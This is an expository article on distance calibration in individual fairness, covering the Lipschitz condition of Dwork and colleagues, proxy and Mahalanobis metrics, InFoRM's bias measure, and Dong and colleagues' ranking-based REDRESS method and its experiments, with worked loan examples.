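# Distance calibration in individual fairness: the problem of absolute distance comparisons and the attempts to solve it

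## Individual fairness and the Lipschitz condition

Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar outcomes. It is a concept from algorithmic fairness, a field of computer science that studies programs used to decide matters such as who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or bail. Many definitions in the field compare groups, for instance by the share of women and the share of men a bank approves, while individual fairness compares one applicant with another.

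Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) formalized the idea in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They argued that statistical parity, a familiar group test that requires each outcome to occur at the same rate in every group, permits treatment that looks blatantly unfair from the individual's point of view. A firm can meet it at the interview stage by inviting enough minority candidates without trying to pick the strong ones, and can then cite their poor results as a reason not to hire from that group. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (de Raaij, 2026), a set of Harvard lecture notes, gives an example with two groups of four, each containing two qualified and two unqualified people. A program judges everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other wrongly. Half of each group gets the good outcome, so parity holds, but in the second group it goes to the two unqualified people instead of the two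 qualified ones.

### The condition

Suppose a bank is deciding on loans. Its decision rule, f, assigns each applicant x a probability of approval, and a random draw then settles the case. The similarity metric, d(x, y), is a number for how different applicants x and y are in the respects that matter for lending, so that a small d means a similar pair. The outcome distance, D(f(x), f(y)), is a number for how differently the bank treats them. The rule f is individually fair if, for every pair of applicants,

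D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y).

This is a Lipschitz condition, which means that the output of f may change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The multiple, L, is the Lipschitz constant, and it converts units of d into units of D. Dwork and colleagues wrote the inequality without L, which amounts to setting L = 1. Later papers, such as *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020), include L explicitly.

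Dwork and colleagues offer total variation distance as one choice for D. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's probabilities for each possible outcome. When the only outcomes are approval and denial, it equals the difference between their approval probabilities. An applicant with a 62% chance of approval and one with a 57% chance are ½(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05 apart.

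Without the random draw, the condition would be very restrictive. If the bank gave each applicant a definite yes or no, D would always be 0 or 1, and with L = 1 any two applicants less than 1 apart would need the same decision. In a long line of applicants, each slightly weaker than the one before, the bank would then have to accept everyone or reject everyone. With probabilities, the chance of approval can decrease gradually along the line.

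Suppose two applicants, Ana and Ben, are at distance d = 0.05. With L = 1, their chances of approval may differ by at most 5 percentage points. If the bank would prefer to approve Ana with probability 0.90 and Ben with probability 0.50, it has to narrow the gap. The condition doesn't specify how, so the bank could raise Ben to 0.85 or lower Ana to 0.55. With L = 4, the cap rises to 20 points, and the bank could keep Ana at 0.90 and raise Ben only to 0.70. The condition also no longer constrains any two applicants more than 0.25 apart, because their cap exceeds 100 points.

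The bank could get the same effect by leaving L at 1 and multiplying every d by four. L therefore has no meaning apart from the units of d, and we can't judge whether L = 4 is lenient until someone specifies how different two people at d = 0.05 are.

The condition only limits differences in treatment. It does not require the bank to tell a good risk from a bad one, and a bank that gives everybody the same probability of approval satisfies it for any d and any L, because the left-hand side is then always zero. Such a rule is useless to a lender, so Dwork and colleagues pair the condition with a loss function, which measures how bad each outcome for each person is for the decision-maker. They then look for the rule with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition. With total variation as D, this is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.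 The loss function also represents the lender's own aims. One lender may want to reach people with poor credit and another people with good credit, and both can comply with the same d.

Total variation never exceeds 1, which its proposers acknowledge as a weakness because d must then use a matching scale, very near 0 for similar people and near 1 for very dissimilar ones. Their alternative divides the larger of the two people's probabilities by the smaller for each outcome, then takes the logarithm of the largest ratio. The two measures can give very different results. Approval chances of 50% and 55% are 0.05 apart in total variation, as are chances of 1% and 6%. On the ratio measure, the first pair is about 0.11 apart and the second about 1.79, because the second pair's latter applicant is six times as likely to get the loan. So even on the outcome side of the inequality, where every probability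 is known, someone must decide which differences count as equal.

### Where the similarity metric comes from

All of the definition's moral content is in the distance metric d. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that they had no such metric to offer, and called justifying its availability "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework".

Dwork and colleagues described the metric as specific to a task, since two people can be alike as borrowers and unlike as patients. Ideally it captures the truth about who is similar to whom; failing that, it is the best approximation society can agree on. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, later called this "society's best understanding" of similarity for the task. The metric is public, and open to argument and continual refinement. Dwork and colleagues expected that it would typically come from outside the company that wants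 to classify people, with a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it. This fits their framework, in which that company is not trusted.

They also argued that such metrics are already in use, though not under that name. A bank that uses credit scores relies on a judgement about which borrowers are alike, and a college that combines grades with test scores does the same for applicants. Some admissions offices add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups, which amounts to deliberately adjusting d. They concede in a footnote that the credit score is a slightly awkward example, because a single number is more naturally seen as a measure of quality than of similarity.

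An example in the same paper shows how much the Lipschitz condition depends on d. A protected group makes up a tenth of the population. The metric splits the population into two clusters, roughly by credit score, with people inside a cluster very close together and the clusters very far apart. The high-score cluster contains 10% of the protected group and 90% of everyone else. The Lipschitz condition permits a lender to show good loan terms to that cluster and poor terms to the other. This is defensible if d accurately reflects ability to repay, but the condition still counts it as fair if d reflects the effects of unequal opportunity. For this reason, Dwork and colleagues discuss changing the metric so that the strongest members of the protected group count as close to the strongest members of the majority.

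*Fairness Through Awareness* suggests that existing machine-learning techniques could help build d for pairs within one group, but that comparing people from different groups might require human insight and domain knowledge. It imagines a panel of experts who could give the true distance between two people and, because experts are expensive, raises the question of how few queries would be enough. The paper assumes throughout that one metric applies to everyone, and leaves open whether applying different metrics to different people could make sense.

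Regulators have mostly not supplied a metric. Mukherjee and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no widely accepted metric for most machine-learning tasks, and that practitioners had dismissed individual fairness as impractical for that reason. Ilvento had called the need to construct a metric the most significant barrier to using the idea. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, still describe the missing metric as the bottleneck. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, observe that the principle can be applied only after someone has specified a meaningful structure of comparison.

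The Lipschitz condition requires whoever supplies the distance function d to provide meaningful numerical distances, not just an order of similarity. The bank must know that Ana and Ben are 0.05 apart, as well as that Ana is more like Ben than like Carla, because Ana's and Ben's chances may differ by at most L times that distance. If a regulator doubled every distance, the order of similarity would stay the same, but every permitted gap would double.

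### The distances people use

In the strict sense a metric is a distance with certain properties. No distance is negative, and everyone is at distance 0 from themselves. The distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, which is symmetry. And a detour through a third person is never a shortcut: d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality. (Textbooks usually add that two different points are never at distance 0, a clause that fairness researchers are happy to drop, since two different people may be alike in every relevant respect.)

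Dwork and colleagues note that their distance d need not obey the triangle inequality, but breaking it does little to loosen the fairness constraint. Suppose d puts Ana 0.05 from Ben, Ben 0.05 from Carla, and Ana 0.90 from Carla. Total variation distance does obey the triangle inequality, so with L = 1 Ana's and Carla's chances of any outcome can differ by at most 10 percentage points, and the 0.90 has no effect.

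Without the true metric, researchers often use a proxy distance, a convenient formula applied to whatever features the data record. Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each feature. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, use it "for simplicity", though they acknowledge that a faithful choice requires deep knowledge of the case. They divide the outcome gap by the Euclidean distance for each pair of people and count a model as individually fair if the 99th percentile of those ratios is at most 1. That threshold is only as meaningful as the units of the features, which may mean very little.

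Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two people's lists of features, and it looks only at proportions. Describe applicants by income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. Someone with an income of 2 and a debt of 0.5 is at cosine distance 0 from someone with an income of 8 and a debt of 2, since debt is a quarter of income for both. Their Euclidean distance is about 6.2. A lender who cares about the debt ratio will prefer the first answer and a lender who cares about the size of the income will prefer the second, and no mathematics settles which lender is right. (Cosine distance, incidentally, breaks the triangle inequality.)

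Most attempts to do better than a proxy use a Mahalanobis distance, which weights and combines the feature differences through a matrix M:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ M (x − y)).

M must be positive semidefinite so that the quantity under the root is never negative. In an example with three applicants, Ana has income 5 and debt 1, Ben has income 8 and debt 1, and Carla has income 5 and debt 3.

| Distance from Ana | Ben (income differs by 3) | Carla (debt differs by 2) | Closest to Ana |
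|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (M has 1 and 1 on its diagonal) | 3 | 2 | Carla |
| Mahalanobis (M has 0.25 and 4 on its diagonal) | 1.5 | 4 | Ben |

Both matrices are diagonal. The second gives less weight to income and more to debt, which changes Ana's nearest neighbour from Carla to Ben. A change of units could cause the same switch by accident. If the bank records debt in thousands but leaves income in tens of thousands, Carla's Euclidean distance from Ana rises from 2 to 20 while Ben's stays at 3.

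Off-diagonal entries let a difference in one feature offset a difference in another. If the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere, an applicant with one unit more income and one unit more debt than Ana is about 0.63 away from her, while an applicant with one unit more income and one unit less debt is about 1.90 away. Both are 1.41 away in Euclidean distance.

A Mahalanobis distance is a Euclidean distance measured after a linear change to the features. Olson and colleagues point out that writing M as AAᵀ turns the problem into finding an embedding A, a new set of coordinates in which straight-line distance is the right one. In the table's second row, that means halving every income and doubling every debt before measuring the distance.

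Learning a suitable M, or any other distance function, from data or human judgements is called metric learning. Other methods use no formula and start from a similarity matrix, a table of how similar each pair of people is. Methods for graphs (networks of linked people or items) commonly assume that the whole table is available. Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, consider this assumption often unrealistic because the computation is heavy and expert labels are expensive. A network of a million users has about 500 billion pairs.

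Metric learning researchers usually drop the square root from the Mahalanobis formula because the squared form is more convenient, as *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (2013) explains. Mukherjee and colleagues write their fairness metric that way. The squared form is not strictly a distance, but *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) defends it because it preserves which pairs are closer and which are further apart. That is enough for finding nearest neighbours, but the Lipschitz condition depends on the distances themselves. With L = 0.1, the distances of 1.5 and 4 in the table allow Ana's chances to differ from Ben's by up to 15 points and from Carla's by up to 40. Squaring the distances gives 2.25 and 16, which raises the cap for Ben to 22.5 points and removes the limit for Carla. A different L cannot fix this, because the value that brings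 Ben's cap back to 15 points still leaves Carla's above 100. Two versions of d can therefore rank pairs identically and still permit different gaps in people's chances. *Individual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks*, by Dong, Kang and colleagues, also objects that comparing absolute distances fails to calibrate the differences between one person and another.

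## Why a single distance scale can misjudge people

In 2021, while trying to make graph neural networks individually fair, Dong and colleagues objected to the Lipschitz condition on two grounds. These models predict something about each person in a network from that person's features and those of their contacts, and some lenders use them to score applicants partly by their social connections. The first objection is that the constant L is hard to set, because d and D come from different spaces and may not share a unit. The second is that comparing absolute distances "fails to calibrate the differences between different instances", where an instance is one person in the network.

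Dwork and colleagues had already acknowledged the problem with the Lipschitz constant L, since total variation distance only works if the similarity metric d has a matching scale. The complaint about calibration is harder to define because it could refer to several different problems.

### The measure they wanted to replace

In the slides for their conference talk, Dong and colleagues identified *InFoRM* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2020) as the earlier work they were objecting to. That paper proposed a way to measure and reduce individual unfairness in graph mining, which extracts rankings, clusters and similar results from networks. Jian Kang and Hanghang Tong co-wrote both papers, so they were partly revising their own work.

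InFoRM starts from a similarity matrix S, in which S[i, j] is high when persons i and j are alike. Y[i] is the list of numbers that the algorithm outputs for person i. The results are fair if, for every pair,

‖Y[i] − Y[j]‖² ≤ ε / S[i, j].

The left side is the squared straight-line distance between the two outputs, and ε is a tolerance. This is a Lipschitz condition in which 1/S serves as d, the squared distance as D, and ε as L. If two people have a similarity of zero, the bound is infinite, so the condition doesn't constrain their outputs.

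Kang and colleagues thought it might be too restrictive to demand this of every pair. They multiplied both sides by S[i, j] and added up all the pairs:

Σᵢ Σⱼ S[i, j] ‖Y[i] − Y[j]‖² = 2 Tr(Yᵀ L_S Y) ≤ mε,

where m is the number of non-zero entries in S. L_S is the Laplacian of S, a matrix with each person's total similarity to everyone else on the diagonal and the individual similarities, with a minus sign, everywhere else. (It has nothing to do with the Lipschitz constant.) Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace form is a compact way to write the weighted sum, and Kang and colleagues call Tr(Yᵀ L_S Y) the bias of the results. To reduce it they edit the network, add the bias to the model's training objective as a penalty, or adjust the outputs afterwards.

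Suppose a model gives Ana a 0.90 chance of a loan, Ben 0.50 and Carla 0.40, and that ε is 0.1.

| Pair | Similarity | Squared gap | Bound on squared gap | Contribution to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.125 | 0.128 |
| Ana and Carla | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Ben and Carla | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.005 |

The bias is 0.158. Each pair appears twice in S, so m is 6 and the double sum is 0.316, well under the limit of 0.6. The model passes even though Ana and Ben break their own bound, because slack in one pair can offset a breach in another. But if a developer uses the bias as a penalty in training, it mostly affects how the model treats Ana and Ben, whose pair contributes four fifths of the bias.

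The absolute distances that Dong and colleagues objected to are calculated as the reciprocal of similarity, 1/S. A fall in similarity from 0.9 to 0.8 increases the distance from 1.11 to 1.25, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 increases it from 5 to 10. If similarity has a maximum of 1, two people with identical records are at distance 1 instead of 0, and with ε at 0.1 the bound still allows their chances to differ by about 32 percentage points. Another decreasing function of S would preserve the order of similarity but change all of these bounds, and the data give no reason to prefer the reciprocal.

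### Six people and a bound of 25

Dong and colleagues illustrate the calibration problem with six people, u1 to u6. Their figure gives the outcome distance D between every pair, and the argument uses the rows for u1 and u2.

| Outcome distance from | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | u5 | u6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0 | 90 | 85 | 30 | 95 | 90 |
| u2 | 90 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 3 | 2 |

The Lipschitz condition allows outcomes to differ by at most L · d, which is 25 for u1 and u4 and also for u2 and u4. The outcomes of u1 and u4 differ by 30, which breaks the bound, although u4 is by far the closest person to u1. The outcomes of u2 and u4 differ by 20, which meets the bound, although u4 is the second-furthest person from u2. Dong and colleagues conclude that the condition places no fairness constraint on u1 and u4, who need one, but does place one on u2 and u4, who could probably do without it.

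This treats a violated inequality as an exemption. In Dwork and colleagues' framework, the inequality is a hard constraint on the decision rule. The gap of 30 between u1 and u4 exceeds the bound of 25, so the rule is unfair and must be changed until the gap is 25 or less. The gap of 20 between u2 and u4 requires no change. This is the result Dong and colleagues wanted. InFoRM doesn't exempt u1 and u4 either, since its sum includes every pair with non-zero similarity and a wider gap adds more to the bias.

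Another weakness of the figure is that it measures closeness by outcomes. The person nearest to u1 is the one whom the model already treats most like u1, which is poor evidence of who resembles u1. If a bank wrongly rejects a good applicant, the applicant's nearest neighbours in outcomes will be the other people it rejected. The figure shows only one thing about actual similarity, which is that L · d is the same for both pairs, so u1 and u2 are equally similar to u4. Given only that information, it seems right to give both pairs the same cap.

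(The numbers are also impossible for a strict distance. If u1 is 30 from u4 and u4 is 20 from u2, then u1 can be at most 50 from u2, and the figure has 90. The argument doesn't depend on this, but a bank that measured D by total variation could never see such a table.)

The example therefore fails as an objection to the Lipschitz condition. A better version of the objection concerns who is close to whom under d instead of D.

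### Four problems in one word

A complaint that distances are "uncalibrated" may refer to any of four things.

One problem is that d and D can have different units. If d counts standard deviations of income and D is a difference in probability, nobody can say offhand what L should be. Dong and colleagues had this difficulty in mind when they called L hard to specify.

A single scale can also misjudge people because some parts of the population are more crowded than others. Suppose the distance d runs from 0 to 1 and the Lipschitz constant L is 1. In a crowded part, neighbours are 0.02 apart, so the condition keeps their chances of approval within 2 percentage points of each other. Elsewhere, two people are each other's nearest peers but are 0.30 apart, so their chances may differ by 30 points. The condition allows the same difference between two people at opposite ends of a line of sixteen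 in the crowded part, each 0.02 from the next. If people deserve to be treated like their nearest peers, the condition gives the isolated pair hardly any protection.

A fixed cut-off has the same problem. Zhao and Ng compare two people only if they are within a radius τ of each other, which is the same for everyone. They warn that a small τ leaves some people isolated, while a large one connects people who are not meaningfully alike. With τ at 0.05, neither person in the isolated pair has any peers. With τ at 0.30, they are each other's peers, but someone deep inside a long line of people 0.02 apart has 30 peers, most of them much less similar to that person than the nearest ones are.

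The distance may also weight features wrongly. In the earlier example of income and debt, changing the weights changed Ana's nearest neighbour, so a bank that uses the wrong weights can compare her with the wrong person.

Finally, the same recorded value may mean different things in different groups. Two students might both score 600 on an admissions test, one after two years of private tutoring and the other at a school with no advanced classes. If distance is computed from test scores, the distance between them is 0, so the college must give them the same chance of admission even if it believes one has more promise.

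Dwork and colleagues give a formula that helps separate these problems. They write d* for the right metric, the one their panel of experts would give, and define the distortion of a substitute metric d as the largest value that either d/d* or d*/d takes over all pairs of people.

If d is four times d* for every pair, the distortion is 4, but this does little harm, because only the units are wrong and setting L to ¼ corrects every cap. Now suppose d is four times d* for some pairs and half of d* for others. With L at ¼, the first kind of pair gets the right cap and the second gets a cap one eighth the proper size. With L at 2, the second kind gets the right cap and the first gets one eight times too large. No value of L works for both. Crowding, wrong weights and group differences, where they are errors, all make the ratio of d to d* vary from pair to pair. The case of the two students is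 worse, because d is 0 where d* is not, so their cap is zero whatever the value of L.

### The defence that the metric is at fault

A defender of the Lipschitz condition can answer that these objections apply to the metric d, not to the condition itself. Dwork and colleagues wrote that the metric "expresses ground truth". If it does, equal distances mean equal similarity by definition, so the distances need no calibration.

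On this view, the isolated pair has no grounds for complaint. Two people 0.30 apart are as different as the people at the two ends of the line of sixteen, even if neither has a closer peer. A bank may have only two self-employed applicants, a dentist with a full practice and a professional gambler. Each may well be the other's nearest peer, but the bank has good reason to treat them differently. A rule that required similar outcomes for nearest peers at any distance would protect the gambler but undermine the principle that *similar* people should receive similar outcomes.

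The defence is logically sound, but critics object on practical grounds that nobody has d*, the right metric, and that a guarantee that holds only for d* is of little use to people who must work with a substitute.

*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) covers models that predict how long patients have until an event such as a relapse. It argues that humans must define similarity based on context, and that calculating the difference between two people's attributes cannot replace that definition. Defenders and critics of the condition would both agree, but critics would add that researchers keep calculating the difference anyway.

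Dong and colleagues call their similarity matrix an "oracle" and remark that in practice humans determine it, but in their experiments they compute it in two ways. One is the cosine similarity of the recorded features, which for their citation network are counts of the words in each paper's abstract. The other is the Jaccard similarity of two people's connections in the network, which is the number of contacts they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* (2022), a literature review, credits the ranking approach with avoiding the need to identify a similarity function and so achieving "a natural calibration across individuals". But REDRESS, Dong and colleagues' ranking method, needs a similarity matrix to be supplied before it can rank anyone.

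### Proxy distances in 2025 and 2026

Recent work gives the critics' reply a good deal of support. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues chose Euclidean distance for simplicity. Zhao and Ng also use Euclidean distance to measure their radius τ, after standardising the features to put them on a common statistical scale. Standardising ensures that switching from dollars to thousands of dollars does not change the result. But it also gives a one-standard-deviation difference the same weight in every feature, whether or not the feature matters for the decision.

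Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, study systems that recommend music, videos and films. Their unfairness score, which is close in form to InFoRM's weighted sum, multiplies the similarity of each pair of users by the difference in how good their recommendations are, then averages the results over all pairs. They compute similarity from users' past activity, by cosine or Jaccard, then rescale it so that the least similar pair in each dataset gets 0 and the most similar gets 1. A similarity of 0.8 between music listeners therefore may not mean the same as 0.8 between film viewers.

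The choice between the two formulas changes the size of the score. On one set of film ratings, a standard recommender scored 0.055 with cosine similarity and 0.033 with Jaccard, although its recommendations were the same. The ranking of the seven recommenders tested on that dataset hardly changed. Someone looking for the fairest system could therefore use either formula, but a regulator who set a limit of 0.04 would pass or fail the same system depending on the formula.

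Rampisela and colleagues also write that there is "no single ground truth" for what makes two users similar. If that is true beyond recommender systems, there may be no d* for experts to report, which is a deeper problem for the defence than a shortage of expert labels.

*Metric-Fair Prompting* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the Lipschitz condition to language models. The individuals it compares are 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam, most of them about a patient. A separate model turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings determines how alike the questions are. The method pairs each question with its nearest neighbour and gives both to the language model Qwen3-14B, with instructions to pick out the decisive clinical features and give similar cases similar scores. Accuracy rose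 to 84%, from 68% when the model received one question at a time.

That is a large gain, but it is weak evidence about fairness or the distance. Accuracy doesn't measure whether similar questions received similar scores. The new prompt also makes several changes at once, any of which could have helped: the model is given two questions together, follows a prescribed way of reasoning, and reviews its answer when a question that appears in two pairs has received conflicting answers.

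The pairing also shows the opposite problem to crowding, because every question gets a partner even if its nearest neighbour is distant. The three most similar pairs have similarities of 0.96, 0.90 and 0.83, so nearly all pairs are at 0.83 or below, and the prompt's request for consistency applies to them too.

Researchers have also kept using InFoRM's measure despite the objection to it. The 2025 survey *Graph Learning* describes InFoRM and REDRESS as two approaches to the same problem. Salganik and colleagues explain that REDRESS was an attempt to avoid InFoRM's comparisons of absolute distance, but they still use InFoRM's bias measure to train and evaluate their own models. Jian Kang is also an author of their paper.

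### Which of the problems remain

The units problem persists, although it is the easiest to solve in principle. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines models that make several predictions at once, such as a hospital patient's risk of death and length of stay. An audit of such a model counts only the part of a gap between predictions that exceeds a tolerance. Researchers commonly derive this tolerance from distances inside the model's own embedding, so it varies from model to model. On MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, the average tolerance ranged from 0.275 for one training method to 0.416 for another, a factor of 1.51. A gap of 0.40 exceeds the smaller tolerance by 0.125 but falls within the larger one. A model can therefore look fairer just because its embedding is more spread out.

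Ding and colleagues fix one tolerance in advance and apply it to every model. On a second hospital database, this moved one method from last of seven to first, and the previous leader to second. The evidence for this change in ranking is weak because it comes from three runs, and the leading methods' scores differ by less than they vary between runs. The audit also draws pairs of patients at random and compares a prediction for one task with a prediction for another, so its results concern units more than whether similar patients get similar predictions. The spread in tolerances is better supported than the change in ranking. A shared tolerance makes models comparable, but Ding and colleagues acknowledge that people who know the field must still choose the reference it is based on.

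Crowding is a fault only when the distance is wrong, though it can be a sign of that. Suppose a bank records income in millions of dollars and uses the difference as d. Applicants earning $40,000 and $60,000 are 0.02 apart, with many others near them. Applicants earning $1 million and $1.3 million are 0.30 apart, with few others near them. These distances are backwards for a small personal loan, because either millionaire could repay it easily, while earning 50% more makes a real difference to the other two. If the bank takes the natural logarithm of income first, the lower earners are 0.41 apart and the millionaires 0.26. The complaint about the isolated pair was justified here, and correcting d resolved it. The complaint was mistaken for the dentist and the gambler, whose distance of 0.30 should stand. A bank cannot distinguish these two cases by counting the people nearby.

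The weights are still wrong wherever a general-purpose formula replaces a judgement about the task. One of the pairs that Wang and colleagues present as highly similar consists of two questions about the abstract of the same drug trial. One asks why the standard error is larger in one group of patients, and the other is about how to establish whether the changes in the trial are statistically significant. The embedding picks up their shared subject and vocabulary, but the answer to one does not help answer the other.

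Differences between groups are the hardest to remove, because they may not appear in the recorded features. Dwork and colleagues suggested matching each member of the protected group with a counterpart in the majority. The adjusted metric they discuss for affirmative action would change distances between groups but preserve those within each group, except possibly for rescaling. A Mahalanobis distance that includes group membership as a feature can make a limited version of this adjustment, in effect adding a fixed number of points to one group's test scores. It cannot add 100 points at the top of the range and 20 at the bottom, which is one reason some methods compare people by their percentile within their own group.

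Keeping only the order of similarity and discarding the distances would solve the units problem, since changing units doesn't alter the order. It would not fix wrong weights or differences between groups, which put the wrong people at the top of the list. It would help with crowding only if the proxy gets the order right, which it may not. For example, if a third wealthy applicant earns $720,000, the applicant earning $1 million is closer in raw dollars to that person (a gap of $280,000) than to the one earning $1.3 million (a gap of $300,000). In logarithms the order reverses, with gaps of 0.33 and 0.26 respectively.

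## Replacing distances with similarity rankings

Suppose a regulator is sure that Ben is more like Ana than like Carla, but doesn't know whether Ana and Ben are 0.05 or 0.10 apart. The regulator can't apply the Lipschitz condition without that number, but can still rank Ana above Carla in similarity to Ben. The bank ranks Ben's peers by how similar they are to him, ranks them again by how similarly it treats them, and checks whether the rankings match. It never compares a distance between people with a difference in outcomes, so the two don't need a shared unit and nobody has to choose L. Crowding also matters less, because Ben's nearest peer ranks first whether that peer is 0.02 or 0.30 away.

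Dong and colleagues made this their definition of individual fairness. They start from a given similarity matrix, S, and compute a second matrix, Ŝ, of how similar the model's predictions are for each pair of people. The predictions are individually fair if, for every person i, the two matrices put everyone else in the same order. For any two other people j and m,

S[i, j] > S[i, m] must imply Ŝ[i, j] > Ŝ[i, m].

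This test detects a fault that InFoRM's total missed. In the earlier loan example, Ben's similarity is 0.8 to Ana and 0.5 to Carla, so Ana should rank first for him. But his chance of approval is 40 percentage points from Ana's and only 10 from Carla's. Raising his chance from 50% to 70% puts it 20 points from Ana's and 30 from Carla's, and the rankings by similarity and by chance of approval then match for all three people.

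### How REDRESS works

REDRESS trains a graph neural network to come closer to satisfying this definition. Such a network represents each person as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list by mixing in the lists of the person's contacts. It uses the final lists to make predictions. For a dataset of papers instead of people, these can be the probabilities that a paper belongs to each of nine subject categories.

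Rankings are awkward to train on. Computers train neural networks by making many small changes to a model's internal numbers, each in the direction that lowers a loss. A small change usually leaves a ranking exactly as it was, so the ranking gives no direction to follow. Dong and colleagues therefore replace each list with many questions about pairs of peers. For person i and peers j and m, they turn the similarities of the predictions into a probability that i is more like j than like m, using the sigmoid function:

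P̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(Ŝ[i, j] − Ŝ[i, m]))).

The number α controls how sharply the probability responds to a difference in similarity. The target, P, is 1 if the given matrix S puts j closer to i, 0 if it puts m closer, and ½ if they tie. The cross-entropy loss measures how far the probability is from the target:

loss = −P log P̂ − (1 − P) log(1 − P̂).

In this example, Ben is i, Ana is j and Carla is m. REDRESS measures the similarity of predictions by cosine, but this example uses 1 minus the gap between two people's predicted chances to simplify the arithmetic. Ben's similarity is 0.6 to Ana and 0.9 to Carla. With α = 1, P̂ is 0.43. The target for P̂ is 1, so the loss is 0.85. After the correction that raises Ben's chance to 0.70, the similarities are 0.8 and 0.7, P̂ is 0.52 and the loss falls to 0.64.

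Mistakes near the top of a list matter most, since individual fairness concerns similar people. REDRESS therefore multiplies each pair's loss by the amount that NDCG@k would change if the two peers swapped places. NDCG@k is a standard score for rankings and recommendations that runs from 0 to 1. Salganik, Diaz and Farnadi (2022), in *Analyzing the Effect of Sampling in GNNs on Individual Fairness*, write out the version that REDRESS uses. Each of the top k people on the model's list contributes

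(2^s − 1) / log₂(1 + place),

where s is that person's similarity in the given matrix. The score is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum for the correct order. Ben's original list has Carla first and Ana second, which scores 0.88 even though it is completely reversed. Swapping them would raise the score to 1, so the weight on this pair is 0.12.

The last step adds the weighted fairness loss to the ordinary prediction loss, which REDRESS calls utility:

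L_total = L_utility + γ · L_fairness.

The developer chooses γ, which sets how much weight matching the rankings gets relative to accuracy. Unlike L, it doesn't limit how differently the model may treat two people. Dong and colleagues tested values from 0.0001 to 10,000 and found that small ones had little effect, while moderate ones improved the rankings with little loss of accuracy. Large values worsened both, because the model could not reach a good ranking in the training time allowed.

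The full loss would take a great deal of computation, because it has a term for every person and every pair of that person's peers. Dong and colleagues reduce the number of terms in two stages. They first keep only pairs in which at least one peer is in the person's top k, since swapping two people further down can't change NDCG@k. They then require both peers to be in the top k. For the ACM citation network, which has 16,484 papers, setting k = 10 removes almost all of the terms.

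| Pairs of peers included | Growth | Comparisons for ACM |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | n³ | 2.24 trillion |
| At least one peer in the top 10 | n²k | 2.7 billion |
| Both peers in the top 10 | nk² | 742,000 |

These counts leave out the work of finding the top ten, and of filling the similarity matrix in the first place.

The second cut also hurts fairness, because REDRESS takes the top ten from the model's own predictions instead of from S. If Ana's closest peer by S is fifteenth on the model's list, her part of the loss leaves that peer out and only reorders the ten people the model already treats most like her. Adjustments for other people may still bring the peer closer, since one model makes all the predictions. The people most affected are those the model has badly misjudged, such as good applicants whom a bank wrongly rejects.

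Although the definition uses only the order of similarities, the training method and the score also use their size. The right value of α depends on the scale of the prediction similarities, much as the right value of L depended on the units of d. With α = 10 instead of 1, Ben's loss is 3.05 before the correction and 0.31 after it. NDCG similarly depends on the scale of the input similarities. According to Salganik and colleagues, the REDRESS code adds 1 to each cosine similarity and multiplies the result by 5 to increase the differences among close peers. This changes Ben's similarities from 0.8 and 0.5 to 9 and 7.5. The correct order of his list stays the same, but the score for his reversed list falls from 0.88 to 0.80 and the weight on the pair rises from 0.12 to 0.20. A regulator who can supply only a similarity ranking could therefore state Dong and colleagues' definition, but could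 not calculate their score without making up similarity values.

### The 2021 experiments

Dong and colleagues tested REDRESS on six networks. In the ACM network and two co-author networks, one in computer science and one in physics, the model predicts the field of a paper or an author. In BlogCatalog, Flickr and Facebook, it predicts which users are linked. They tried two graph neural network designs on each dataset and two versions of the similarity matrix, the cosine similarity of features and the Jaccard similarity of contacts, for a total of 24 settings. They compared REDRESS with an ordinary graph neural network, the same neural network with InFoRM's bias penalty, and Pairwise Fair Representations (PFR), which transforms the features before training.

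Two of the settings, both using a standard design called a graph convolutional network (GCN), show the range of results. All figures are percentages. AUC is the chance that a model scores a real link above a false one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Method | ACM, feature similarity: NDCG@10 | ACM: accuracy | Facebook, shared contacts: NDCG@10 | Facebook: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 47.33 | 72.49 | 16.55 | 95.60 |
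| InFoRM | 39.79 | 68.03 | 15.18 | 96.66 |
| PFR | 31.20 | 67.88 | 19.53 | 94.87 |
| REDRESS | 49.13 | 71.75 | 27.73 | 92.66 |

REDRESS had the highest NDCG@10 in all 24 settings. Compared with the ordinary network, accuracy or AUC fell by at most 4.5 points in 16 settings and rose in the other eight. Dong and colleagues suggest that the fairness loss sometimes helps by reducing overfitting. Some of the fairness gains are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. On the physics network with shared contacts, NDCG@10 rose by 23%, from 1.57 to 1.93 out of 100.

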